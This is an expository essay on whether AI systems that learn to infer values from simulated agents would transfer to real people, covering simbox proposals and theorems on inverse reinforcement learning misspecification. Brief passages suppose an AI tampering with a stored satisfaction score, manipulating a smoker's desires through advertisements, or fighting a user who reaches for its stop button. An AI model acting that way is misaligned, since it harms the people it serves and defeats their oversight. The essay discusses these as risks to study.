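# The gap between synthetic training agents and real human decision-makers

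## Learning to infer values from simulated agents

AI alignment is the attempt to build artificial intelligence that pursues what people want. Nobody can write down what people want completely enough for a machine to act on, so much alignment research has the machine learn it instead. *Value inference* means working out what an agent wants from what it does or says. An AI could learn to do this by studying people, but that is slow and expensive, and there is no record of people's true values to check its answers against. A few writers have therefore suggested that the AI practise on *synthetic agents*, which are artificial decision-makers, hand-coded or trained, that stand in for people during training or testing. If value inference is a general skill, a system that has mastered it on thousands of simulated agents should also be able to infer the values of real people.

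A system that learns to infer values from simulated agents may not work as well on people. People are biased and inconsistent, can do only limited computation, and take many of their goals from the society around them. A simulated agent may have none of these traits. Moving from such agents to people is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system trained on and those it encounters in use, and machine-learning systems often fail when this happens.

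### Reading a reward function off behaviour

Most work on value inference splits an agent into two parts. The *reward function* gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The *planner* is the process, good or bad, by which the agent turns its reward function into actions. For example, a commuter choosing between the bus and the train might have a reward function that scores quick journeys high and crowded ones low. Her planner is how she gets from those scores to a choice, which could be by comparing timetables carefully or by taking the same route as last year out of habit.

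An observer sees only a commuter's journeys. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the standard way to infer a reward function from such behaviour, given an assumption about how the person plans. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour.) The inference depends heavily on the planning assumption. One bus ride proves that the bus suits the commuter better if she always picks the best option, but even a hundred rides prove little if she travels by habit.

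Nobody picks the best option every time, so researchers often assume *Boltzmann rationality*, under which an agent chooses better actions exponentially more often:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and Q(a) is the total reward it can expect if it does. Dividing by the sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks actions with higher expected reward. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action. Suppose the commuter's expected reward is one unit higher for the train than for the bus. With β at 0.1 she takes the train on slightly more than half of days, with β at 1 on 73%, and with β at 5 on more than 99%.

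To infer values, the observer runs the formula in reverse. He tries out candidate reward functions and favours those that make the journeys he saw most probable. If the commuter took the train on seven days out of ten, the formula fits when β times the difference in Q equals the logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85. An observer who takes β to be 1 will conclude that she prefers the train by 0.85 units, while one who thinks she chooses sloppily, and sets β at 0.1, will conclude that she prefers it by 8.5. Neither can tell from her journeys who is right, and mathematical results show that the ambiguity extends well beyond this one parameter.

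Boltzmann mistakes are also easier for an observer to allow for, because they are random and worse mistakes are rarer. People can make the same serious mistake repeatedly, and an observer who relies on the Boltzmann formula will interpret it as a preference. This error is called *misspecification*, a mismatch between the planner an inference method assumes and the one the agent has.

### Two versions of the proposal

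The more ambitious version is Jacob Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. Cannell posted it on a web forum for alignment research in September 2022, and readers know it by its short title, *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future, and Cannell uses it as a simpler stand-in for the agent's values. A simbox is a simulated world, sealed off from ours, where agents are born, grow up, cooperate, compete and die without ever learning that it is a simulation. The simplest one could be a text adventure narrated by a language model. Later ones would resemble the game Minecraft, and the most elaborate would be fantasy worlds in which magic takes the place of technology.

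An agent in a simbox starts out selfish because it needs some drive in order to learn. To get along, it has to predict the other inhabitants, and in doing so it builds models of what they want. The designers then connect those models to the agent's own motivation, so that by the end of its development it acts on a weighted average of the others' goals. Making this connection is hard because the relevant circuits could form anywhere in a very large network. But Cannell thinks the central difficulty is balancing the selfish and altruistic drives while the agent develops. The agent may learn too little about the world and the others in it if it turns altruistic too soon, or may already be both powerful and selfish if it turns too late.

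Human judges watch from outside and score how closely each agent's actions match what the others would want. In the final test, one agent wins supreme power over its world. It can either give up its life to revive and empower everyone else, or keep the power to their detriment. Cannell also proposes reviving the losers and asking them which winner's world they would rather live in. He would accept an AI that is only as altruistic as the most altruistic people.

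Cannell wrote in a forum exchange that the approach is meant to handle distribution shift by "generalizing beyond specific human values". The agents should learn to serve others across a wide variety of characters, situations and values, so that real people become one more case. He cited people's sympathy for animals, and even for imaginary creatures, as a sign that the brain's mechanism for caring about others is very general, perhaps too general.

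*Alignment and Deep Learning*, a post by the forum user Aiyen, proposes a simpler version with only two agents, a user and a predictor. The user has a goal in a virtual world such as XLand, DeepMind's simulated environment for training agents on many different tasks, and the predictor has to infer that goal. Training scores the predictor on how well it predicts the user's goal and how well its own actions fulfil it. Aiyen wanted both scores because a system trained only to predict might dissect human brains to improve its accuracy. The scoring uses the goal the user had at the start of the interaction, so the predictor gains nothing by changing the user into someone easier to please.

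Aiyen compared learning values to learning the board game go. Nobody could write down the rules of good play, yet AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, learned to beat a champion. Values are likewise easier to recognise than to define. Aiyen conceded that human morality, unlike a game of go, is not trivial to score. Simulated users are meant to provide the missing scores.

Cannell wants to test designs more than individual minds. After a design passed, its builders would train it again outside the simbox, where it could learn about people directly. Aiyen would carry the trained predictor itself into the real world, along with any assumptions it had learned about how agents behave. Misspecification therefore threatens Aiyen's version more directly, but it could also affect Cannell's. Cannell says the brain's method of attaching inborn drives to learned concepts misfires when early experience doesn't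 stay close to what evolution prepared it for, as when a young animal imprints on the wrong parent. A design that copies this method could misfire in the same way if its early experience changes.

Neither post reports an experiment. Aiyen thought a usable version would probably require breakthroughs, and admitted having no idea yet what they would be.

### What simulation offers

The great advantage of a synthetic agent is that its real reward function can be known, which provides a *ground truth*, or correct answer, for scoring inferences. A programmer who gave a character the goal of collecting blue cubes can check whether the predictor inferred that goal. No one can check a claim about a person's values this way, because even the person may be mistaken about them.

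Aiyen's version has more of this advantage than Cannell's. If the inhabitants of a simbox develop their own goals as they grow up, no programmer has written those goals down, so the designers must again infer them from behaviour. This is presumably why Cannell relies on panels of judges, tools for inspecting an agent's thoughts, and the verdict of the resurrected losers. These methods are better than any we have for studying people, but they don't give the designers a known set of goals to check their inferences against.

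Simulated agents are also easy to copy, and designers can vary them as much as they like. Mistakes made in a simulation do little harm outside it. Cannell observes that engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation, and he thinks it reckless to try out a powerful AI for the first time on the only world we have. If an AI tyrannises a village of simulated characters, its makers learn something useful without harming real people, though Cannell also raises the question of what they owe the characters.

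A reader of Aiyen's post offered the analogy that best explains why people expect skill at inferring values to transfer from simulated agents to humans. OpenAI had trained the controller of a robot hand in many simulations, each with different physical parameters. The controller never saw the real world in training, but it could cope with real physics because it had learned to cope with so many simulated versions. Similarly, the predictor would meet so many kinds of user in training that a human would be one more kind. Aiyen called the analogy excellent.

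Varying the simulation works when reality falls inside the range of the variations, or close to it. The engineers of a robot hand know which quantities matter, such as friction and weight, and can measure them well enough to choose a range that contains the true values. Nobody has a comparable list for human decision-making. A designer could give simulated users a million different goals but make every one of them a competent planner, and real people would still fall outside the range covered in training.

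Failure is also harder to notice. A robot hand that cannot cope drops the object, but an AI that misreads someone's values may keep that person satisfied for a long time. The reader who recognised that Aiyen wanted a system to learn how to learn values immediately worried that it might not generalise to humans. Aiyen hoped that practice on enough different agents would be sufficient, and suggested testing whether the predictor could reconstruct the user's whole neural network. This is a good test for simulated users, but Aiyen admitted that it would be hard to check against humans.

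Another participant, rvnnt, made the same point about training. In the simulation, the predictor learns from a score, but the real world has no built-in score for human values, so rvnnt asked what the predictor would learn from there. Aiyen suggested that the predictor's own model of human values, once good enough, could guide further learning. To rvnnt, this sounded like giving a growing AI a fixed and possibly mistaken picture of what people want and letting it proceed from there. A milder suggestion in the same discussion was that a modest amount of human data might be enough, since the system would already have general abilities and would need people only to specify the goal. That seems more promising, but it gives up part of the original appeal, because it relies on human data where simulation was supposed to replace it.

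### Cannell's reasons for expecting transfer

Cannell argues that "Value Learning is not the challenge" because an agent that lives among other agents must predict what they will do. Modeling their goals and plans is the efficient way to do this, so any capable learner will end up with such models even if no one asked for them. In his view, theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, either is inverse reinforcement learning or includes it. He concludes that values come "for free" with a suitable social upbringing.

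A system that lives successfully among others probably has some internal model of what they are after, but that model can predict well and still get their values wrong. The two observers of the commuter, who disagreed tenfold about how much she liked the train, would make exactly the same forecast of her next ten journeys. A reward function and a planner can predict behavior accurately in combination even if each is wrong. A system that serves people needs the right reward function, because it will act on that alone.

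It also matters whom the agent has learned to model. Cannell suggests in a note that people understand others partly by reusing their own emotional circuits, which works because other people's circuits are similar. An AI would need some similar resemblance to us. Cannell expects this resemblance partly because artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the breadth of human ability, will learn from human language and knowledge, and what a mind becomes depends mostly on the data it learns from. He concludes that AGI will mostly share whatever cognitive biases humans have, and cites work from 2022 that found human-like patterns of reasoning in language models. Cannell uses this point to argue that AI will not be alien to us, but it also suggests that a machine with similar biases might recognise human errors as errors when inferring our values.

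Cannell's safety rules conflict with the idea that a human upbringing will make AI resemble us. A simbox is safe because its inhabitants know nothing of computers or the modern world, and Cannell insists that nobody should share humanity's accumulated knowledge with an untested AGI. So the agents whose altruism the judges measure will not have had the upbringing that is supposed to make them like us, and an agent will get that upbringing only after the tests are over. Cannell might answer that a simulated culture can be human in the ways that matter. He does say that AGI will grow up in human information environments "whether simulated or real", and human writers would design his worlds. That is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend entirely on how realistic the simulated society is.

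*Blog post review* (2022), a sympathetic assessment of Cannell's proposal, mainly doubts that the simulation could be realistic enough. The reviewer expected the simulated inhabitants to be less capable than humans, though more capable than the characters in current video games, and feared that no one could afford enough computing power for a convincing world. A small village would probably expose many kinds of psychopath, but testing how an AI treats outsiders would require a larger simulation. A reader of the review argued that the test is useless unless the other agents are intelligent and humanlike, which the reader thought would require uploads, digital copies of human minds. That requirement would defeat the purpose of the proposal, since anyone who could copy a human mind would have much less need of substitutes. Neither the reviewer nor the reader could say how humanlike the agents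 must be if they are not uploads, and that is a question for experiment.

### Two objections to Aiyen

A reply to Aiyen raised the objection that matters most for the rest of the subject. The reader liked the idea but pointed out that a learner needs both a reward function and an "irrationality model", an account of how the agent makes mistakes. The reader's example was a smoker who wants to quit but finds it hard. If the simulated users in training mostly did what they wanted, or complained about things they actually wanted, the predictor will infer that the smoker wants to keep smoking while complaining about it. To get the right answer, the designers would have to put unwanted addictions into the training data on purpose. The same goes for loss aversion, favouring one's own side, and anything else that people would count as a bias in themselves.

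Aiyen first responded that a human psychologist might well agree with the predictor. This has some merit, since people disagree about whether an addiction is part of a person's values or interferes with them. Aiyen then proposed getting around this question by having the AI assume that the smoker wants both to relieve the craving and to avoid the harm. A sufficiently powerful AI could provide both by suppressing withdrawal or curing lung cancer, but Aiyen granted that a less powerful one might just keep the smoker smoking.

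The objection still applies, because it concerns where the predictor's assumptions come from. Critics of IRL have long complained that researchers must specify a model of human error in advance. In Aiyen's scheme, a neural network learns this model from simulated users, but someone still has to build those users. The scheme therefore shares IRL's problem of specifying a good model, as was said in the same discussion, but the specification is now in the training data, where it is harder to see than in the inference method.

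The other objection comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety with a focus on brain algorithms. It appeared without a full introduction, but it can be attributed to Byrnes because it sorts the possibilities into "social-instinct" and "controlled" AGIs, the two paths he describes in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, and promises more in a later post of the series. He imagined an infant AI that is rewarded for helping the characters in its virtual world and later meets real people, already disposed to help. Byrnes thought this "not crazy", but he worried that the programmers would build the characters badly and that the AI would learn strange lessons from them that don't carry over to humans.

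Byrnes also worried about what goal the AI would learn. Suppose the simulation stores the user's satisfaction as a number in the computer's memory. An AI that cares about the user and an AI that cares about the number will both behave perfectly as long as neither can access the memory, and will behave differently once they can. A flawless record in the simulation therefore doesn't show which of the two the training has produced. Aiyen had designed the scoring to deny any reward for tampering with the user, but Byrnes argued that a score shapes an AI only through situations that come up in training.

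In the series itself, which he revised in January 2026, Byrnes is more critical of the idea that a good upbringing could be enough. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, sometimes with violent results. He thinks a social environment produces human values only in a mind that already has something like human social instincts, and that an AI that keeps learning after release will adapt to the world it encounters regardless of its upbringing. He accepts that childhood has a lasting effect and is worth designing carefully. He also thinks sandbox testing could add to the evidence of safety, but doubts it would be enough, even combined with tools for reading the AI's internal workings.

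### Three gaps between simulated agents and people

A simulated agent can be close to a real person in one respect and far from one in another, so it is more useful to ask in what respects they differ than whether the agent is humanlike. People on different sides of this debate often write as though simulated agents were either humanlike or not.

Real people may make decisions differently from the simulated agents used in training. The standard example is a smoker whose planning fails in a systematic way that was absent from the training, so the predictor incorrectly infers a desire it could otherwise have identified. Boltzmann-style random error is easy to add to a simulated agent, but adding realistic error requires knowing how people err.

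Even if people pursued their goals faultlessly, those goals might differ from a simulated agent's. A character in a virtual world might want a cube on a shelf, whereas Byrnes guessed in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* that fully describing a human reward function would probably take thousands of lines of pseudocode. Cannell, who generally favours simpler accounts of human motivation, found that reasonable. Byrnes also told Aiyen that humans do not have utility functions, the fixed scales of preference that economists assign to ideal agents, and that they sometimes want their goals to change. Aiyen's scoring rule holds users to the goal they had at the start, which is a sensible precaution against manipulation but would teach the predictor to disregard a change of mind. Whether goals like ours could arise in a simulated society is a separate question.

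Real people may also react to the AI differently than simulated agents do. A person who knows that a machine is studying her may explain herself, put on a show, or do less because she expects help. Aiyen's most attractive example, in which the owner of a tea-making robot reaches for its stop button, depends on such reactions. Aiyen argued that a robot with the right training would let him press the button, since he would rate a fight with the robot very poorly. But the robot could learn this only if the users it trained with had sometimes reached for a button and had disliked being fought.

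Each gap needs a different remedy. Designers can vary goals almost without limit by drawing reward functions at random, although these may not include any that resemble ours. To vary planners usefully, they need evidence about how real people choose. To get reactions right, they probably need to involve real people or a good imitation of them. When a system that did well in simulation fails with people, the failure alone will not show which gap caused it.

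## What behaviour can reveal about values: mathematical results

Of the three gaps, the difference in how real and simulated agents make decisions has attracted the most mathematical work. The theorems concern how much an observer could learn about a person's values from their behaviour. That depends on which planners the observer considers, as the example of a smoker shows.

### A smoker with three possible planners

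Suppose a man smokes on eight evenings out of ten. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that smoking is worth ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39, more to him than abstaining. On this reading, he is a contented smoker who likes cigarettes more than he minds their consequences and abstains at random.

He may instead have *present bias*, which in its simplest form means giving only half weight to anything in the future. Say each cigarette gives him pleasure worth 3.39 at once and does 4 worth of harm later, to his health and finances. In the evening, smoking scores 3.39 − 4/2 = 1.39, so he too smokes 80% of the time. With the later harm at full weight, smoking is worth 3.39 − 4 = −0.61 to him, so he is a reluctant smoker, and an AI that served his values would help him quit. However long the observer watches, his evening behaviour looks the same as the contented smoker's.

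A different kind of choice can distinguish the two smokers. Suppose the man must also decide a day ahead whether to smoke, and stick to his decision. The contented smoker still chooses to smoke 80% of the time. For the reluctant smoker, the pleasure and the cost now both lie in the future, so he halves both. Smoking scores (3.39 − 4)/2 = −0.31, and he chooses it about 42% of the time. An observer who considers both planners can usually tell which man he is watching within about two dozen such choices.

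If an observer considers only the Boltzmann planner and sees equal numbers of evening and day-ahead choices, he will conclude that smoking is worth 0.46 to the man, the value that best fits the average rate of 61%. More data will make him more confident in this estimate but won't correct it.

Considering both planners may not be enough either. A hypothetical forgetful smoker fully foresees the costs but, when he isn't craving a cigarette, remembers only half of how much he enjoys one. He makes the same choices as the reluctant smoker, both in the evening and a day ahead, but smoking is good for him by his own standards because his pleasure (3.39) exceeds his cost (2).

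| Smoker | Pleasure | Cost | Planning error | Smokes, deciding that evening | Smokes, deciding a day ahead | Real value of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 3.39 | 2 | none | 80% | 80% | +1.39 |
| Reluctant | 3.39 | 4 | halves everything in the future | 80% | 42% | −0.61 |
| Forgetful | 3.39 | 2 | halves future pleasure only | 80% | 42% | +1.39 |

### Every reward function fits every policy

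The smoker is one case of a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagined an observer who knows how a person's environment works and knows the person's *policy*, a complete account of what the person would do in every situation. Watching the person would teach him nothing more, because he can already predict everything the person would do. He still has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

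Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner p produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The smoker's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting to smoke, wanting to quit, or wanting only to collect stamps and being very bad at pursuing that goal.

IRL researchers already knew that behaviour can leave a reward function ambiguous. If a person always acts optimally, for example, observers can remove much of the ambiguity by watching the person in many different environments. More observation doesn't remove the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also used an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an AI does for a person whose planner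 it knows nothing about, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring simple explanations doesn't pick out the true planner-reward pair. This preference, known as Occam's razor, seems a natural reason to dismiss the incompetent stamp collector, and scientists rely on it because infinitely many theories fit any set of data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of each pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

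Three very simple pairs fit any policy at all:

- The person wants nothing, and his planner is a bare list of what he does.
- The person wants to do exactly what he does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates everything he does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any program that produces a compatible pair can also produce the policy with a few extra lines of code, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few lines of code can also turn the policy into any of these three absurd pairs, so all three are close to the minimum complexity for a compatible pair.

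The other half of the argument starts from the true planner and reward function, whatever they are. If we reverse the reward function, so that everything good becomes bad, and also reverse the planner, so that it does with −R what it used to do with R, the two changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. The reluctant smoker becomes a man for whom smoking is worth +0.61 and who tends to choose whatever looks worse to him. This description is only two minus signs longer than the true one, so a preference for simplicity hardly distinguishes them. An AI that acted on the reversed description would do the opposite of what the man wants.

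Armstrong and Mindermann proved these claims for any programming language that can express operations such as negation briefly. It seems a minor worry that someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the true pair, and that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. A larger gap is that they only conjectured that the pair we would endorse is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that our judgements of rationality contain many details that behaviour doesn't settle. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a planner would have to include the size of each such effect. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals change their minds about which of their own choices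 were rational.

This evidence is persuasive but not a proof. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity still can't distinguish the true pair from the reversed pair, because the two are about equally simple.

### Normative assumptions and replies to the theorem

People can work out what others want, and they often agree about who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share some assumptions they didn't get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example might be that people who repeatedly pay to be prevented from doing something probably don't want to do it.

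The theorem therefore counts against Cannell's claim that values come automatically with a social upbringing, but it fits his suggestion that people understand each other by reusing their own emotional circuits. Assuming that others are built like oneself is a normative assumption, and people may have evolved to make it.

Some people who heard the argument proposed other measures of simplicity. One proposal counted running time as well as program length, since a planner that compares every action with a stored policy is slow. Armstrong and Mindermann answered that a planner able to recognise this kind of reward function could skip the comparison and run the policy directly. Another proposal limited the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone, but each absurd pair already has a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Requiring the two to be similarly complex would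 exclude the three absurd pairs in their pure form, but not mixtures of them, and none of these measures would exclude the reversed pair.

Another reply is that apparent irrationality may be the best use of limited brainpower. If so, an observer could work out which planners to expect by asking what a mind with human limits ought to do. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this would be extremely difficult in practice, and also objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection seems too strong, since an observer could learn the limits from psychology without assuming anything about evolution's goals. But the observer would still need the normative assumption that people use their limited brainpower well.

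An observer might also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two goals are exact opposites in this hand. If Alice is a computer program, reading her code could show which goal she has, provided that its variables mean what their names suggest. Simulated agents have this advantage over people, because nobody knows which parts of a brain correspond to which variables.

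How an AI splits a person's behaviour also affects what it will do to that person. Suppose an AI shows the smoker advertisements, and he goes from smoking on eight evenings to smoking on all ten. He may have learned from the advertisements about something he wanted, or they may have exploited a weakness in his planner, and his behaviour fits both accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an AI may have a reason to change people even if it thinks the new desires are very unlikely to be genuine, because the ease of satisfying those desires can outweigh the low probability. Aiyen's scoring rule guards against this only if the predictor can identify the user's original goal.

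The most practical reply is that no working system starts out knowing nothing about planners. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and saw "no reason for despair", because there is a lot of room between assuming Boltzmann rationality and assuming nothing except simplicity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describe the theorem as a result about learning the planner and the reward function together from a single stream of behaviour. An observer who already knows something about the planner is in a better position, though that knowledge will never be perfect.

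### When an almost correct planner is good enough

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved two theorems, one discouraging and one encouraging, on how much harm a small error about the planner can do. They described the reward function by a set of parameters θ, such as the place someone is trying to reach. They measured the error as the assumed planner's KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the real planner.

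The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any finite set of observations and any limit on the planner error, however small, there is a possible human who stays within the limit but whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong, with a squared error in θ of more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this human by giving him a strong attraction to tiny ranges of actions around the ones the observer recorded. The ranges are so narrow that they barely affect his overall behaviour, but they contain all the observer's evidence. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, which seems right, since his quirks would have to coincide with the actions the observer happened to record.

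Their encouraging theorem limits the average error:

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ* is the true parameter, θ̂ is the observer's estimate, and D is the average divergence between the real planner and the assumed one, given the true reward function and the situations the person encounters. The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to D, so a more accurate model of how people plan gives a tighter guarantee about their values.

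The theorem requires that the data single out one true θ and that both planners be *strongly log-concave* in θ, with c measuring how strongly. Roughly, this means that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it can't become attractive again as θ rises further. Most simple preferences behave this way, but Hong and colleagues found an exception in a grid of only nine squares, where going up is best for low and high values of θ but not for values in between.

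A Boltzmann observer who knew that smoking was worth −0.61 to the reluctant smoker would expect him to smoke on about 35% of evenings, but he smokes on 80%. D is therefore large, and the theorem, which helps observers who are already nearly right about the planner, doesn't guarantee an accurate inference here.

Even then the guarantee can be weak. Hong and colleagues also calculated how large D can get when the observer misjudges how much someone discounts the future. Suppose a task has five actions and rewards of up to 3, and the observer assumes that each step into the future multiplies a reward by 0.98 when the real factor is 0.97. Their formula then allows D to be as large as 500, which is too large to be a useful limit. The case for optimism therefore rests mainly on their experiments.

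The first experiments used simulated people on a grid of 32 squares, where a distant goal was worth 3, a nearer stopping place was worth 1, and lava was a trap. Moves failed to go as intended 30% of the time. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk and others were too short-sighted. The observer had to infer how much the goal was worth, assuming that they planned well apart from random noise. In three layouts, the error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the divergence between the actual and assumed planners. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, with simulated players who misjudged the engines or were still learning.

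Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people from their lab's university, Berkeley, playing Lunar Lander, and trained one network to imitate the pooled recordings. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the landing pad was, using a model of the player that mixed near-perfect play with the imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the share of imitation in the mixture increased, and no small error in the model led to a very large error in the inferred position.

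This evidence is encouraging, and it involves real human mistakes. But the observer had to infer only one number, the researchers had assigned everyone the same goal, and pooling the recordings removed the differences between players. The mistakes were also failures of skill. A player who crashes short of the pad was still heading roughly towards his goal, whereas the reluctant smoker's mistakes take him away from his.

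### Which planning errors IRL tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of Oxford University worked out more exactly which errors matter. They asked when an observer who assumes the wrong planner will still infer a reward function that recommends the right behaviour. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will do so if the person sometimes takes every action and, in every situation, takes the best action more often than any other. It doesn't matter how the remaining mistakes are distributed.

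The contented smoker meets this condition, but the reluctant smoker doesn't, because he usually does what is worse for him. Adding random error to simulated agents therefore does little to help a predictor with someone whose most common choice is a mistake.

An AI that can't provide the best outcome has to choose among worse ones, so knowing the best behaviour may not be enough. It also needs to rank all possible policies correctly. Skalse and Abate proved that a Boltzmann observer is guaranteed a correct ranking only if he is wrong about nothing except β, the reliability parameter. An error in β doesn't affect the ranking because it scales all the inferred values by the same factor, which is why the two observers of the commuter disagreed about how much she liked the train but not about whether she liked it. If an observer assumes perfect rationality, any error in his assumptions about how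 the person chooses can make the ranking wrong.

They also found that observers need to know exactly how much the person discounts the future and how the person's actions affect the world. They expected a small error to do only a little damage, but left this for later work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the damage can be large. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. An observer who has the discount factor even slightly wrong can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

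Rewards can shift between the present and the future without affecting behaviour. Suppose a person multiplies rewards by 0.98 for each step of delay, and can go somewhere directly or make a detour that takes two steps. If the reward for the first step of the detour rises by 980 and the reward for the second falls by 1,000, the change is worth 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0 to this person, so he behaves as before. To an observer who uses 0.99, the change is worth −10, which may make the detour no longer seem worthwhile. Larger shifts of this kind affect the observer's valuation more, but still can't be detected from the person's behaviour.

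Errors about how the world works cause similar trouble, including when the observer knows the facts but the person doesn't. A smoker who wrongly believes that filters make cigarettes harmless will look to a well-informed observer as if he doesn't care about his health.

These results seem to contradict those of Hong and colleagues, who found that a small error about discounting does limited harm, but the two studies make different assumptions about what the observer already knows about the reward function. In the grid experiments he knew everything except the value of the goal, so he couldn't add 980 in one place and subtract 1,000 in another. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function and ask for a guarantee that covers the worst one. They accept that excluding strange reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but point out that we must then be sure not to exclude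 the true one.

They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. Doubling a reward function counts as a large error by that measure but changes no decision, while two tiny reward functions can be almost identical by it and lead to opposite decisions. They add that real data rarely identify a single reward function, and that nobody has shown how often strong log-concavity holds. These are fair criticisms of the theorem, but they apply less to the experiments, where the unknown number had a plain meaning. Together the two sets of results suggest that value inference can tolerate a small error in the model of the planner if the observer already knows a good deal about what the person might want. An observer has much more of that knowledge when the person is aiming for a landing pad than when the question is what they want from life.

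Knowing the right planner may not be enough to infer a present-biased person's values. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies agents who don't discount the future by a constant factor per step. Behavioural research suggests that people are like this, since they tend to discount steeply at first and more gently later. The paper concludes that IRL generally can't learn enough about such agents to identify the best policy for them. This can happen with the smoker, even if the observer knows that he halves future costs. Smoking on 80% of evenings fits both a pleasure of 1.39 with no cost and a pleasure of 6.39 with a cost of 10. Smoking is worth +1.39 in the first case and −3.61 in the second.

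*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem beyond rewards to how far behaviour reveals an agent's whole model of the world, including its beliefs about cause and effect. It works out which actions the agent might take, given all the models the observer can't rule out, and gives guarantees for particular kinds of change in the agent's circumstances. A similar approach to inferring values would have the AI keep every account of the smoker's values that fits the behaviour, and avoid actions that would be terrible under any of them.

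### What known goals add

Training on synthetic agents changes the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann posed. Their observer sees only a policy, but the designers of a simulation can show the learner both an agent's policy and the reward function that produced it, for as many agents as they like. A planner that ignores its reward function can't explain why agents with different goals behave differently, and a reversed reward function contradicts the agent's known goal. The learner can therefore rule out the absurd pairs and the reversed pair, and find the planner that connects the simulated agents' goals to their behaviour.

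However, the planner that the learner finds is the one the designers chose. When it meets a real person, whose goals are not on record, it has to assume that the person plans like some agent it has already seen. In terms of probability, its belief about the person's reward function R after seeing behaviour π is:

P(R | π) ∝ P(R) × Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over all the planners p that the learner considers. P(R) and P(p) are its *priors*, the probabilities it gives to each reward function and each planner before it sees the person do anything. The formula treats the reward function and the planner as independent. If the learner has trained only in simulation, both priors come from the simulated population.

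Suppose the designers include nine contented smokers for every reluctant one, and the learner then observes a real man who smokes on eight evenings out of ten. Both kinds of smoker are equally likely to behave this way, so the learner will assign a 90% probability to his being contented, even after a thousand evenings of observation. That figure comes entirely from the mixture the designers chose, perhaps without realising that it contained an assumption about smokers.

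Day-ahead choices can correct the learner only if it gives the right planner some chance at the start. Suppose the man is reluctant. If the learner initially gives this a probability of 1%, about 14 day-ahead choices will typically raise the probability to 50%. If it starts at one in a million, it will typically need about 41. If it starts at zero, no amount of evidence will raise the probability, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A very low prior is therefore a much smaller problem than a missing planner, so designers have good reason to include many kinds of planner, even some they think unlikely.

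A neural network doesn't keep an explicit list of planners, and it may generalise to some that it never saw in training. These theorems don't rule that out, but they give no reason to expect it to generalise in the right direction. The designers could also have the network check whether any planner it has learned fits the person well. If it had learned only about contented smokers, the check would show that none of them smokes at 80% in the evening and 42% when deciding a day ahead, and the network could ask for help instead of settling on 0.46. This would be a valuable safeguard against missing planners, but it wouldn't help when the wrong planner fits perfectly, as when the network has learned about forgetful smokers but not reluctant ones.

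Asking the man whether he wants to quit may well be the best way to find out, but his answer is also behaviour, and in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework it is another part of his policy. To learn from his answer, the AI needs an assumption about how people's statements relate to what they want. If it has trained only in simulation, it will get that assumption from the simulated smokers too.

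## Experiments on artificial agents with built-in biases

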